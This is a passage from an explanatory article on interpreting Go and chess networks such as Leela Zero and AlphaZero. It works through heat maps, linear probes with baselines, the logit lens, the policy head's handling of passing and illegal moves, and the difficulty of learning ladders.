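map(point) = ReLU(Σ weight of plane *k* × activation of plane *k* at that point)

This method requires only one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the derivatives. It is still used for board games, and lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* applies it to networks from the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

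Averaging derivatives over all positions makes sense for photographs, because a dog has the same label wherever it appears. In Go, however, the output is a move at a particular point. Suppose a plane in the final layer has an activation of 3 at both E6 and R3, and that the logit of E6 depends on this plane only at E6, where the derivative is 2. Averaging over the 361 points gives the plane a weight of 2/361, and multiplying by the activation gives 0.017 at both points on the map. R3 then looks as important as E6, although changing the activation at R3 would not affect the logit of E6.

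By the final layer of a deep network, an activation at E6 can depend on the entire board, including a ladder breaker at Q16, so a high value at E6 would not mean that the stones near it were decisive. The map shows where the last layer holds the relevant information, which may be far from the stones it came from.

### Testing whether heat maps find the right stones

*Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go* (Mandai and Kaneko, 2018) tested heat maps on thousands of positions. The network had 16 blocks, played on 9×9 boards, took AlphaGo Zero's 17 input planes, and was trained on two million self-play games by the program Aya. With 400 playouts per move, it won 91% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program.

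Their basic map takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input number and adds up the absolute values at each point. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many copies of the position with random noise added; they used 128 copies. To test a map, they removed the stone at its highest-rated point from all eight boards in the input and measured how much the network's move probabilities changed. If that point was empty, they removed nothing. For comparison, they repeated the test with random points and with the lowest-rated point, using 9,947 positions from 100 games.

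From the middle of the game on, removing the highest-rated stone changed the move probabilities clearly more than removing a random one did. In the opening, removing almost any stone had a large effect. SmoothGrad made little difference to these results.

The maps for the value head also worked in the middle game but failed in the opening, where removing the highest-rated stone hardly changed the evaluation and removing other stones changed it a lot. Mandai and Kaneko suggest that random removals created positions unlike any in the training data. The rule for empty points may also have contributed, because most of the board is empty in the opening, so the highest-rated point may often have had no stone to remove.

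Mandai and Kaneko also made maps for the evaluation after a search. They define this evaluation as the average of the value head's outputs over all positions in the search tree, so its map is the average of those positions' maps. This average is exact if no move captures stones, because playing a stone then only adds a constant to the input and leaves the derivatives unchanged. In 1,000 positions, adding noise at the highest-rated point changed the evaluation more than adding it at a random point.

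Derivatives can still miss large effects, as the liberty filter from the first section shows. At an empty point next to one opposing stone, the filter's sum is −1 and its output is 0. Slightly increasing the input for the player's own stones at that point leaves the sum below zero, so the derivative is 0 and a heat map of this filter would mark the point as irrelevant. But if the player puts a stone there, the output rises to 3.

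Mandai and Kaneko point out that their maps rate single points, while human players usually give reasons that involve a pattern of several stones. *Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves* gets closer to such reasons in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by rating the attacks that pieces make on squares. It finds that the highest-rated attack strongly affects both the move probabilities and the evaluation.

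Even a map that picks out exactly the right stones can be consistent with several different computations. One network might follow the ladder from E6 across the board and find the white stone at Q16. Another might have learned only that ladders towards the upper right tend to fail when White has a stone anywhere on that side. Both would be highly sensitive to Q16. Moving the stone to R10, where it no longer blocks the ladder, would distinguish the two, because only the first network would then start the ladder.

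## Which named Go concepts can be decoded from the layers?

An observer has to study drawings and heat maps position by position and name what they show. To use a linear probe, the simple classifier described in the first section, a researcher instead chooses a named concept first, such as "some group is in atari", and labels thousands of positions by whether it applies.

### How a linear probe works

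Write all the activations of one layer, for one position, as a list *z*. In Leela Zero's largest version this list has 92,416 numbers. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, not the network. For example, if a probe depends on two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Activations of 0.5 and 1 give a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.27. For a concept with several values, such as one, two or three liberties, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement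 Learning* (2025) explains for the puzzle game Sokoban.

Researchers often score a probe by its ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a random position with the concept a higher probability than a random position without it. Suppose a probe gives three positions with the concept probabilities of 0.82, 0.60 and 0.30, and four positions without it 0.70, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.10. The 0.82 is higher than all four probabilities in the second group, the 0.60 is higher than three of them, and the 0.30 is higher than two. The probe therefore ranks 9 of the 12 possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a concept is rare, a probe can get high accuracy by always answering "no", but this does not raise its AUC.

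A network cannot add information about the board to what it receives, but it can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. For example, a probe that takes a weighted sum of the raw board cannot tell whether the stones at D4 and D5 have the same colour. Let *a* be +1 if D4 is black and −1 if it is white, and let *b* be the same for D5. In any weighted sum of *a* and *b*, the scores for black-black and white-white have the same total as the scores for black-white and white-black, so the matching pairs cannot both score higher than both mixed pairs. Two filters followed by a ReLU can detect a match, because ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) + ReLU(−*a* − *b* − 1) is 1 for matching stones and 0 for mixed ones. Some of an untrained network's random filters may happen to do something similar, so a probe that scores better on a layer than on the raw input does not prove that training helped.

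### Probing with teachers' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games from 1994 to 2016. They used 9,524 games on 19×19 boards, with 458,182 comments that had a median length of 14 words. For each of the 30 most frequent Go terms, they labelled a position as positive if its comment contained the term. As a control, they did the same for the 30 most frequent other words in the comments and for 30 more that were about as frequent as the Go terms.

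For four concepts they also wrote rules that check the board itself.

| Concept | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|
| Cut | A move that stops the opponent from connecting two separate groups next turn, and that has at least two liberties |
| Eye | A connected empty area with stones of only one colour around it |
| Ladder | The last liberty of a player's own group, if a move there gives the group exactly two liberties |
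| Wall | Four or more stones of one colour side by side in a row or column |

The ladder rule marks the defender's next move, regardless of how the chase ends. In the ladder from the earlier sections, Black's move at E6 leaves White's stone at E5 with one liberty, F5. Extending there gives White two liberties, F6 and G5, so the rule marks F5. It does so whether White's distant stone is at Q16, where it breaks the ladder, or at R10, where it does not. So a perfect score on this label would not show that a network can tell who wins a ladder.

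Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. The first uses Clark and Storkey's design, with seven input planes for stones, liberties and ko. It learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on an online server, just below the amateur dan ranks. The second is ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero that learned by self-play and takes 17 planes of stones and history. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept on each layer, including the raw input. They used ten-fold cross-validation and reported the average AUC of the best layer.

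The four board patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. The 30 terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and scores varied widely from term to term.

| Term in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | Standard local sequence |
| Fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | Opening |
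| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | Repeating capture |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 | Line of stones |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 | Threat to capture |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | Enclosed empty space |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 | Controlled empty space |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 | Initiative |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 | Towards the centre |

Go terms were easier to predict than control words, and mostly the same terms were easy to predict from both networks, with a correlation of 0.97. The probes decoded the board patterns best from early layers and the terms from middle to late ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that later layers contain abstractions like those in the comments.

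Among the patterns, ladders had by far the lowest AUC. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with Go programs' trouble with ladders, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. But the low AUC and the program's mistakes may have different causes, because the label depends only on liberties near one group, while the mistakes presumably concern what lies further along the ladder's path.

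### What an AUC of 0.69 measures

The probe for the word "atari" reached only 0.69, even though the imitation network's input already marks every atari. One input plane marks the player's own stones with one liberty, and another marks the opponent's, so a probe that adds these two planes detects every atari on the board without error before the network has computed anything. The low score is evidently due to how reviewers write rather than what the network encodes. Reviewers often leave an atari unmentioned because both players can see it, and they often discuss things that never happened in the game. The word "eye" scored far below the pattern average for the same reason, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.96 is weak evidence about which concepts the networks encode better.

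High scores are open to doubt too, because the three most predictable terms all belong mainly to the opening, when few stones are on the board. A probe can count stones with a weighted sum of the raw input, so it might predict "fuseki" without any information about what a good opening looks like. Stone count could also help predict walls and eyes, which become more common as the board fills up. Comparing only positions with the same number of stones would remove this shortcut.

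One of the control words, "opponents", reached 0.85 in the imitation network and 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, where only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues plausibly suggest that such words tend to occur with certain Go concepts. If so, a high AUC for a word does not identify the concept that the probe has found.

The imitation network scores 0.06 lower than ELF OpenGo on ko, even though it has a ko plane. That plane marks a point only while the ko ban is in force. After a ko threat and its answer, the ban is over and the plane is empty, but the fight goes on and a reviewer may well be writing about it. ELF OpenGo's history planes still show the recent captures. This difference in inputs may explain the gap, and Tomlin and colleagues also point to it, but the networks differ in strength and training too, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

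Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs alone can reach, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For "atari", a probe on the number of stones could set the floor. The ceiling would be well below 1, because nobody can predict from a board exactly when a reviewer will mention an atari. If the ceiling were 0.75, a score of 0.69 would be 60% of the way up from a floor of 0.60, but only 14% of the way up from a floor of 0.68.

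Garg shows that the correction can reverse a conclusion. In a network trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data because that data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Without the correction, it would have looked as if the network had lost the concept.

Tomlin and colleagues found the Go terms easier to decode from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy (*p* = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). Together with the peak in later layers, this is good evidence that training made something related to the terms easier to decode. The *p*-value indicates a real difference but doesn't measure its size. The comparison also covers only the terms, so the high scores for board patterns in early layers may owe little to training.

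### Chess concepts during training

Chess researchers can avoid the noise in comments because chess engines contain formulas for many human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues took such formulas from Stockfish 8, added 116 of their own, and used them to label positions from 100,000 human games. They probed AlphaZero, which succeeded DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and learned chess entirely from self-play. Its network has 20 residual blocks with 16,384 activations each. A penalty on large weights limited each probe to a small fraction of these activations.

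They repeated the probing for every block and at many points in training, so each concept's grid of scores includes the raw input and the untrained network as baselines. They added a third baseline with random labels. Many concepts scored low throughout the network until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose steeply over the first blocks and levelled off around the tenth, a rise that neither the input nor random filters can explain.

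Some concepts followed a different pattern. The score for "the opponent threatens checkmate in one move" kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that AlphaZero computes at least one move ahead without any search. Imbalance, Stockfish's term for the value of particular combinations of pieces, could be decoded from early blocks but not from the last. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the value head's output from six Stockfish concepts, and it gave imbalance almost no weight. Probing only an early block would have suggested that AlphaZero evaluates positions partly by imbalance.

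Among the probe's largest errors, 12 rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search plays the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through one.

Even with good baselines, a probe for one concept may really be detecting another that occurs with it. In a longer version from 2021, McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so one cannot change "the queen can be captured" while leaving everything else the same. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes a step from what a chess network encodes towards what it uses, by examining how the moves each layer favours would change the values of Stockfish's concepts.

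### Testing the moves as well as the layers

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Hex players know many useful patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player connects the pieces by taking the other.

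As a control, Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones. Probes easily detected Hex ladders, which run along the edges of the board, but with low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders occur in so few places that a probe can detect them even on shuffled boards.

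The same control would also be appropriate for the Go terms. Shuffling leaves the number of stones unchanged, so a probe that detects "fuseki" from the number of stones would do about as well on shuffled boards, and its selectivity would be close to zero.

The tests of play used 100 boards per concept. In a typical test, the opponent intrudes into a bridge and the program loses unless it completes the connection at once. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The probes also scored lower on this concept.

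During training, play with search improved before the probe scores did, which suggests that search finds the right moves first and the network then learns to encode the patterns as it is trained to imitate the search. Probes worked best on the final layers for patterns that decide the game immediately, and on the middle layers for patterns that are useful only in the long term.

The program could pass many of these tests just by blocking chains that the opponent is about to complete, although its scores did vary between concepts. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the same boards where its layers fail to encode one. To establish that the program's play depends on what its layers encode, researchers have to change the activations themselves, as others later did when studying ladders in Leela Zero.

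Similar tests are possible for Go terms that are hard to define by a rule. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which depends on the rest of the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a set of tests for Go programs based on language models, includes a position where Black can threaten two white stones, but White does better to give them up and play elsewhere. Black's estimated chance of winning is about 1% after the threat and 50% after the best move. This position would distinguish a probe that tracks sente from one that responds to any threat.

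### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that human players do not have. Instead of using labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, with as few non-zero values as possible, that scores each position in the preferred line higher than the corresponding position in a rejected line.

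Suppose there are only two activations, and the preferred line produces (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the rejected line produces (1, 4) and then (1, 2). The weights (1, 0) qualify because they score the preferred line higher at both steps, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The weights (0, 1) fail because they score it lower at the first step, 1 to 4. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested the approach on concepts with known labels. The weights ranked new positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and about 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts.

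To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then trained a weaker version on examples of each concept and kept the concept if this version got better at new examples. Choosing a suitable weaker version and testing it this way removed 97.6% of the concepts. Of the rest, they dropped 27.1% because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

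Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3, and got worse on 2.

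It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for surprising moves in general. They ruled out such an effect in the weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions for comparison, which improved it much less, but they ran no similar comparison with the grandmasters. The concepts also remain hard to put into words. One involves provoking a small weakness near the enemy king so that a queen sacrifice works a few moves later, but Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole idea.

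*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses language models to find board features that account for KataGo's evaluations, rather than starting from a fixed list of terms. One feature measures which player has more stones in groups close to capture (those with at most two liberties). The method treats KataGo as a black box, so it does not show whether any layer contains the feature, but a feature this clearly defined could serve as a label for a probe.

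*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) looked inside very small Go networks that play on a 7×7 board. For each network, Pravetz grouped positions into 64 clusters by the similarity of their 128 final activations, then trained a new policy that receives only the cluster number. Assigning a position to a different cluster changed the policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. When random moves replaced the policy's choices in one cluster, which covered 15.4% of positions, its win rate against the program GNU Go fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for the most common cluster, which covered 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points.

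These interventions show which clusters matter to the new policy, but the clusters are its only input, so it was almost certain to depend on them. The clusters have no names, and clustering the same activations again from a different random start produced noticeably different groups. Winning against GNU Go on such a small board is also weak evidence of strategic concepts, because one policy that gave the same output in every position won 97.2% of its games.

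## Where does a network keep its candidate moves and the legal moves?

Researchers can look for candidate moves without the labels that probes for concepts need, because the policy head already turns the last layer's planes into move scores, and they can work backwards from those scores. Haoxing Du did this in a 2023 study of Leela Zero, the same study on which Wu commented about territory.

### Reading moves from a middle layer

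Normally, only the last of Leela Zero's 40 layers feeds the policy head. Du also fed the head the activations from each earlier layer, which gave a full set of 362 move probabilities per layer. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such tools to non-experts, describes it as a way to see what the model would choose if it had to commit at a given layer.

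In Leela Zero, the result for layer 10 is exactly what the network would output if layers 11 to 39 added nothing. The ReLU at the end of each of those layers would then leave the stack unchanged, because the stack contains no negative numbers.

Du drew the results for two positions. The outline of the position was recognizable even at layer 0, after a single residual block. At layer 10, the brightest points were roughly the moves that the network finally rated highest, but a fair amount of noise remained, and the output did not closely resemble the final policy until after layer 30. Layer 10 comes after 11 blocks, two more than it takes for information to cross the board, so the brightest points there could already depend on the whole position, though the drawings can't show whether they do.

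To measure the resemblance, Du used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the final policy and Q is the policy from a middle layer, then in its usual form

KL = Σ P(*m*) × ln(P(*m*) / Q(*m*)),

where the sum runs over all moves *m*. It is zero if the two policies agree exactly and grows as Q gives less probability to the moves that P favours. Du averaged it over 50 random positions from real games.

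A layer can rank the right moves first and still have a high divergence. Suppose the final policy gives one move 0.6 and another 0.4, while a middle layer gives them 0.03 and 0.02 and spreads the other 0.95 over the remaining 360 moves. The layer ranks the two best moves correctly, but the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If a later layer gives them 0.54 and 0.36, the divergence drops to 0.11. Much of the change between layers 10 and 30 could therefore come from lowering the scores of hundreds of bad moves.

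The logit lens can also miss information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens assumes a middle layer stores information in the format the output stage uses. If Leela Zero held a candidate move in one plane until layer 20 and then copied it to another, applying the policy head before the copy might not reveal the move. A meaningless output at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains no candidate moves. A recognizable policy, like the one Du found, is more informative because it means that the format stays roughly the same through the network.

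### From 256 planes to 362 scores

Leela Zero's policy head is small enough to examine weight by weight. It has the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, which lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list step by step:

1. A 1×1 convolution computes two new planes. At each intersection, it multiplies the 256 activations there by 256 weights and adds up the products, without using any neighbouring points.
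2. A normalization step rescales and shifts the numbers in each plane, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
3. A linear layer computes each of the 362 scores as a weighted sum of all 722 numbers in the two planes, plus a constant.

Du plotted the weights of the last step, a linear layer, and they looked almost like two identity matrices side by side. An identity matrix copies each number to the same position in the output, so a move's score is close to the sum of its values in the two planes, apart from scale. Both planes look like the policy when drawn on the board. Training could have left much of the computation to the linear layer, since it has 261,364 weights and the first step has only 512.

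One of the two planes is shifted down one row, so the value for a move at D11 is at D10. The linear layer undoes this shift. Moves on the bottom line have no place in the shifted plane, so their scores come almost entirely from the other plane.

Each of the two planes is a weighted sum of the 256 planes from layer 39, so Du could also check which of those have the largest weights. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight in the unshifted plane, and channel 24 has the largest in the shifted one. A large weight alone does not prove that a channel matters, because its activations might be tiny. But channel 166 also looks like the final policy when drawn, and channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by a row.

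The planes with negative weights mark illegal moves. In an invented example of how they could work, a candidate plane has an activation of 4 at an empty point and an illegal-move plane has 0. With weights of 1 and −2, the weighted sum is 4. At an occupied point, the activations are 0.5 and 3, so the sum is −5.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The ReLU also limits what the policy head can express, because it turns every negative sum into 0, whether the sum is −5.5 or −0.1. If the linear layer were an exact copy, an illegal move and a merely poor one would get the same score, apart from a constant fixed for each point. For 250 such points to have a total probability of about 0.1%, the best move's score would have to be higher than theirs by ln 250,000, or 12.4.

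### Channel 166 before the last layer

Du also compared channel 166 at earlier layers with the final policy. Activations can serve as logits only at the right scale. Activations of 3 and 1 would make one move 7.4 times as likely as the other, but halving them would reduce that ratio to 2.7. Du therefore chose the scaling factor for each layer that gave the lowest KL divergence over the 50 positions. As a control, Du did the same with the average of all 256 planes, and channel 166 resembled the policy more closely.

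At layer 0, channel 166 is active only at empty points, which Du takes as a clear correspondence with the policy. But a single filter can detect the empty points from Leela Zero's input planes, as the liberty filter in the first section did, and such a filter does not rank the moves. The average of all planes is also an easy control to beat, and a plane with a 1 at every empty point would be a harder one. On a board with 100 stones, dividing the probability equally among the 261 empty points instead of all 362 moves lowers the divergence by ln(362/261), or 0.33 nats. Only a larger reduction would show that channel 166 ranks the empty points at an early layer.

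Channel 166 may start as a map of the empty points, with later layers subtracting from it wherever a move is bad. This would fit Du's observation that most planes keep their role for many layers. Some hold each player's stones all the way through the network. But other planes change roles partway. A layer can wipe a plane by adding large negative numbers to it, so that the ReLU sets its values to zero, and later layers can fill it with something else. A researcher would have to replace the early marks in channel 166 and measure the change to find out whether they affect the final move, as Du did for ladders with channel 118.

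### Passing and the top row

Passing is also a candidate move, but it has no intersection. Its score is a weighted sum of the same 722 numbers, and Du found that the large weights are mostly on the top row of the shifted plane. The shift leaves that row free of moves, so the network can use it for information about passing.

A convolution can easily shift a plane. A 3×3 filter with a weight of 1 on the point directly above and 0 everywhere else moves the plane down by one row. The top row fills with zeros from beyond the board. The original bottom row is missing from the shifted copy but remains in the unshifted one.

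Du suggests that the network uses an edge because play there is less frequent than elsewhere, but adds that play in the corners is even rarer and that using them would interfere less with the moves. The shift may partly explain the use of an edge, since it empties a whole row and no shift could empty only the corners. KataGo does not need such an arrangement because its policy head calculates the score for passing from the means and maxima of planes over the whole board.

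The weights for passing are also irregular in one respect. The unshifted plane contributes weakly to the score for passing, and its third row from the bottom contributes the most. Du therefore predicted that good moves in that row would make passing slightly more likely, even though nothing in the rules of Go connects the two. To test this, Du constructed an artificial position with most of the probability on moves in that row, then rotated it to get four equivalent boards. The moves had essentially the same probabilities on all four, but passing was two to three times as likely on the board with the good moves in the third row from the bottom, so its score was about 0.7 to 1.1 higher there.

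This is better evidence than a drawing, because Du derived the effect from the weights and it would have been hard to guess from the network's play. It confirms how the policy head reads the score for passing. It is still unknown how the network works out whether to pass and how that result reaches the top row. The irregularity probably has little effect in real games. AlphaGo Zero's search, which Leela Zero reimplements, randomly rotates or reflects each position before evaluating it, so an error tied to one orientation tends to average out.

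### How the network learns which moves are legal

Nobody gives Leela Zero's network a list of legal moves. The rules affect its training only through the search, which never tries an illegal move. If π(*m*) is the share of the search that move *m* received and P(*m*) is the probability from the policy head, training minimizes

loss = −Σ π(*m*) × ln P(*m*).

The derivative of this loss with respect to a move's score is P(*m*) − π(*m*). For an illegal move, π(*m*) is always zero, so the derivative equals P(*m*), and training keeps lowering the score as long as the move has any noticeable probability.

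Networks learn which moves are legal well enough for some programs to rely on them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presents MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that looks ahead without using the rules. AlphaZero removes illegal moves at every position in its search, while MuZero removes them only at the current board position. Deeper in the search, MuZero relies on its network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in training.

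However, if the search ignores a terrible but legal move, π(*m*) is zero for that move too, and training lowers its score just as it does for an illegal move. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so even a terrible legal move gets an occasional visit, but these visits only weakly distinguish it from an illegal one. The planes that Du labelled as marking illegal moves might therefore mark all the points where a move is either illegal or terrible.

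What the network has to know depends on why a move is illegal.

| Move | Legal for Leela Zero? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| On an occupied point | No | The stone at that point |
| Retaking a ko at once | No | Nearby stones, now and one turn earlier |
| A single stone with no liberties that captures nothing | No | Whether any surrounding enemy group has another liberty |
| A move that leaves several of the player's own stones without liberties | Yes, unless it repeats a position | The rules allow suicide |

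Occupied points are the simplest case, because the current stone planes already show them.

To detect a ko ban, the network also needs the history planes. Du found that Leela Zero's policy appears very good at avoiding illegal ko captures. We don't know how the network does this, but the calculation can be local. Ko bans a move if the player had a lone stone on that point one turn ago that is now gone, and the stone that captured it stands alone with that point as its only liberty. All of this information lies within two points of the ko, so layer 0 could in principle detect the ban.

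Leela Zero's rules also forbid longer repetitions, such as those that arise when three kos are open at once. The eight boards in the input cover any cycle of up to eight moves. To detect a cycle, the network would have to compare the board after its move with an entire earlier board. Du's observation concerns only simple kos.

Du also found suicide interesting, because whether a move is suicide can depend on stones far away. Du described a move without liberties as forbidden unless it captures something. Wu corrected this in a comment, since Leela Zero trains under Tromp and Taylor's rules, which allow suicide. A single-stone suicide is illegal only because removing the stone recreates the previous position. Suicide with two or more stones changes the board and is generally legal. Many other programs use a version of these rules without suicide, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor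 go rules explained*.

Wu's correction makes the problem smaller, but information must still sometimes travel a long way across the board. Suppose Black wants to play at C10, an empty point with white stones on all four sides. The one at D10 begins a row of 15 white stones that runs to S10, with black stones above and below it. The other white stones around C10 have plenty of liberties. If T10 is empty, White's row has a second liberty, so a black stone at C10 captures nothing and is illegal. If Black has a stone at T10, the move at C10 captures all 15 stones and is legal. T10 is 16 columns away, so this information cannot reach C10 before the eighth residual block. A map of the legal moves at layer 0 would therefore be wrong in some positions, however well the network had learned the rules.

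Du had not tested how well Leela Zero handles suicide. Multi-stone suicide would be a good test of the planes with negative weights, because it is legal but almost always a terrible move. If those planes mark it as strongly as they mark an occupied point, "illegal moves" is too narrow a label for them.

### When later layers override the right move

Du's results suggest that Leela Zero's layers gradually refine a guess about the best move. Work on chess shows that later layers can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek adapted the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like Leela Zero, learns from self-play with search. The chess network is a 15-layer transformer, so each square can receive information from every other square within a single layer.

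They let the policies from different layers play against each other, always choosing the most probable move.

| Policy from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Strength rises with depth, but most of the improvement after layer 5 comes in the last few layers. The ranking of moves also changes late. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of move pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. τ stayed near zero through the middle layers. This does not directly contradict Du's drawings, because τ gives a pair of hopeless moves the same weight as the two best moves.

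The researchers then used puzzles with a single clearly winning move. In many puzzles that the full network got wrong, a middle layer had ranked the winning move first. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles from a set of difficult puzzles that a weaker network could not solve. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the full network ranked a quiet move first in 68.3%.

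The network had often found these solutions by looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the same network solves. The researchers changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then used activation patching on one square at a time. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most important square was where the player's next move would land, two turns ahead. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential of the other squares lowered them by only 0.55. A probe also predicted that later move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz,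 2025) found that the network considers alternative lines and shows signs of looking ahead to the fifth and even the seventh move of a line, though the look-ahead effect varied greatly with the type of puzzle. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original tests on forgotten puzzles, look-ahead worked much as it did on solved ones.

The failure comes after the solution has appeared. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last step of the final layer. The researchers examined how each layer's favoured moves would change Stockfish's measures of king safety and threats, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. They then shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift corrected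 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. Random shifts helped much less, but shifts based on some other chess concepts also helped, so a preference for safety may not be the only cause.

Training did not reward these mistakes. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates the training data spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The late layers probably override that move because doing so works in ordinary games, where sacrifices like these are rare. The ratings show that these layers also make the network strong, so removing them would do far more harm than good.

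Nobody has shown that Leela Zero drops good moves in this way, and Du's measurements could not have revealed it, because they use KL divergence from the final policy as the measure of error. If layer 25 ranked a winning move first and layer 39 ranked a losing one first, layer 25 would be scored as wrong. A better test would use Go problems with one known solution and compare that solution with the top-ranked move at each layer.

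## Can a convolutional network learn to read ladders?

A short routine can play out a ladder and determine who wins, so ladders can supply an almost unlimited number of Go problems, each with one known solution. The ladder is often the first tactic beginners learn, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to defeat KataGo, lists ladders among the known weaknesses of many Go programs, especially early in the game.

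### Why one distant stone is hard to learn

In the ladder that Black starts at E6, a white stone at Q16, 11 columns away, determines the result. The network has to learn that a stone can matter even across a long diagonal of empty points. Liberties are not the difficulty, because every group involved is still small when the players have to decide. Wu found that giving a network liberty counts did not significantly improve its handling of ladders.

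Many Go concepts come in easy and hard versions. A contributor to the Computer-go mailing list pointed out in 2017 that a network can learn simple cases of life and death before harder ones, while a ladder needs many convolutions to work together before the network gets anything right. A network that can follow a ladder for only six steps will misjudge one whose breaker is at the eleventh.

Useful examples are also rare. A strong attacker who sees that a ladder fails does not start it, and a strong defender who sees that it works does not run. Many ladders therefore influence a game without being played out.

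### Training on ladders alone

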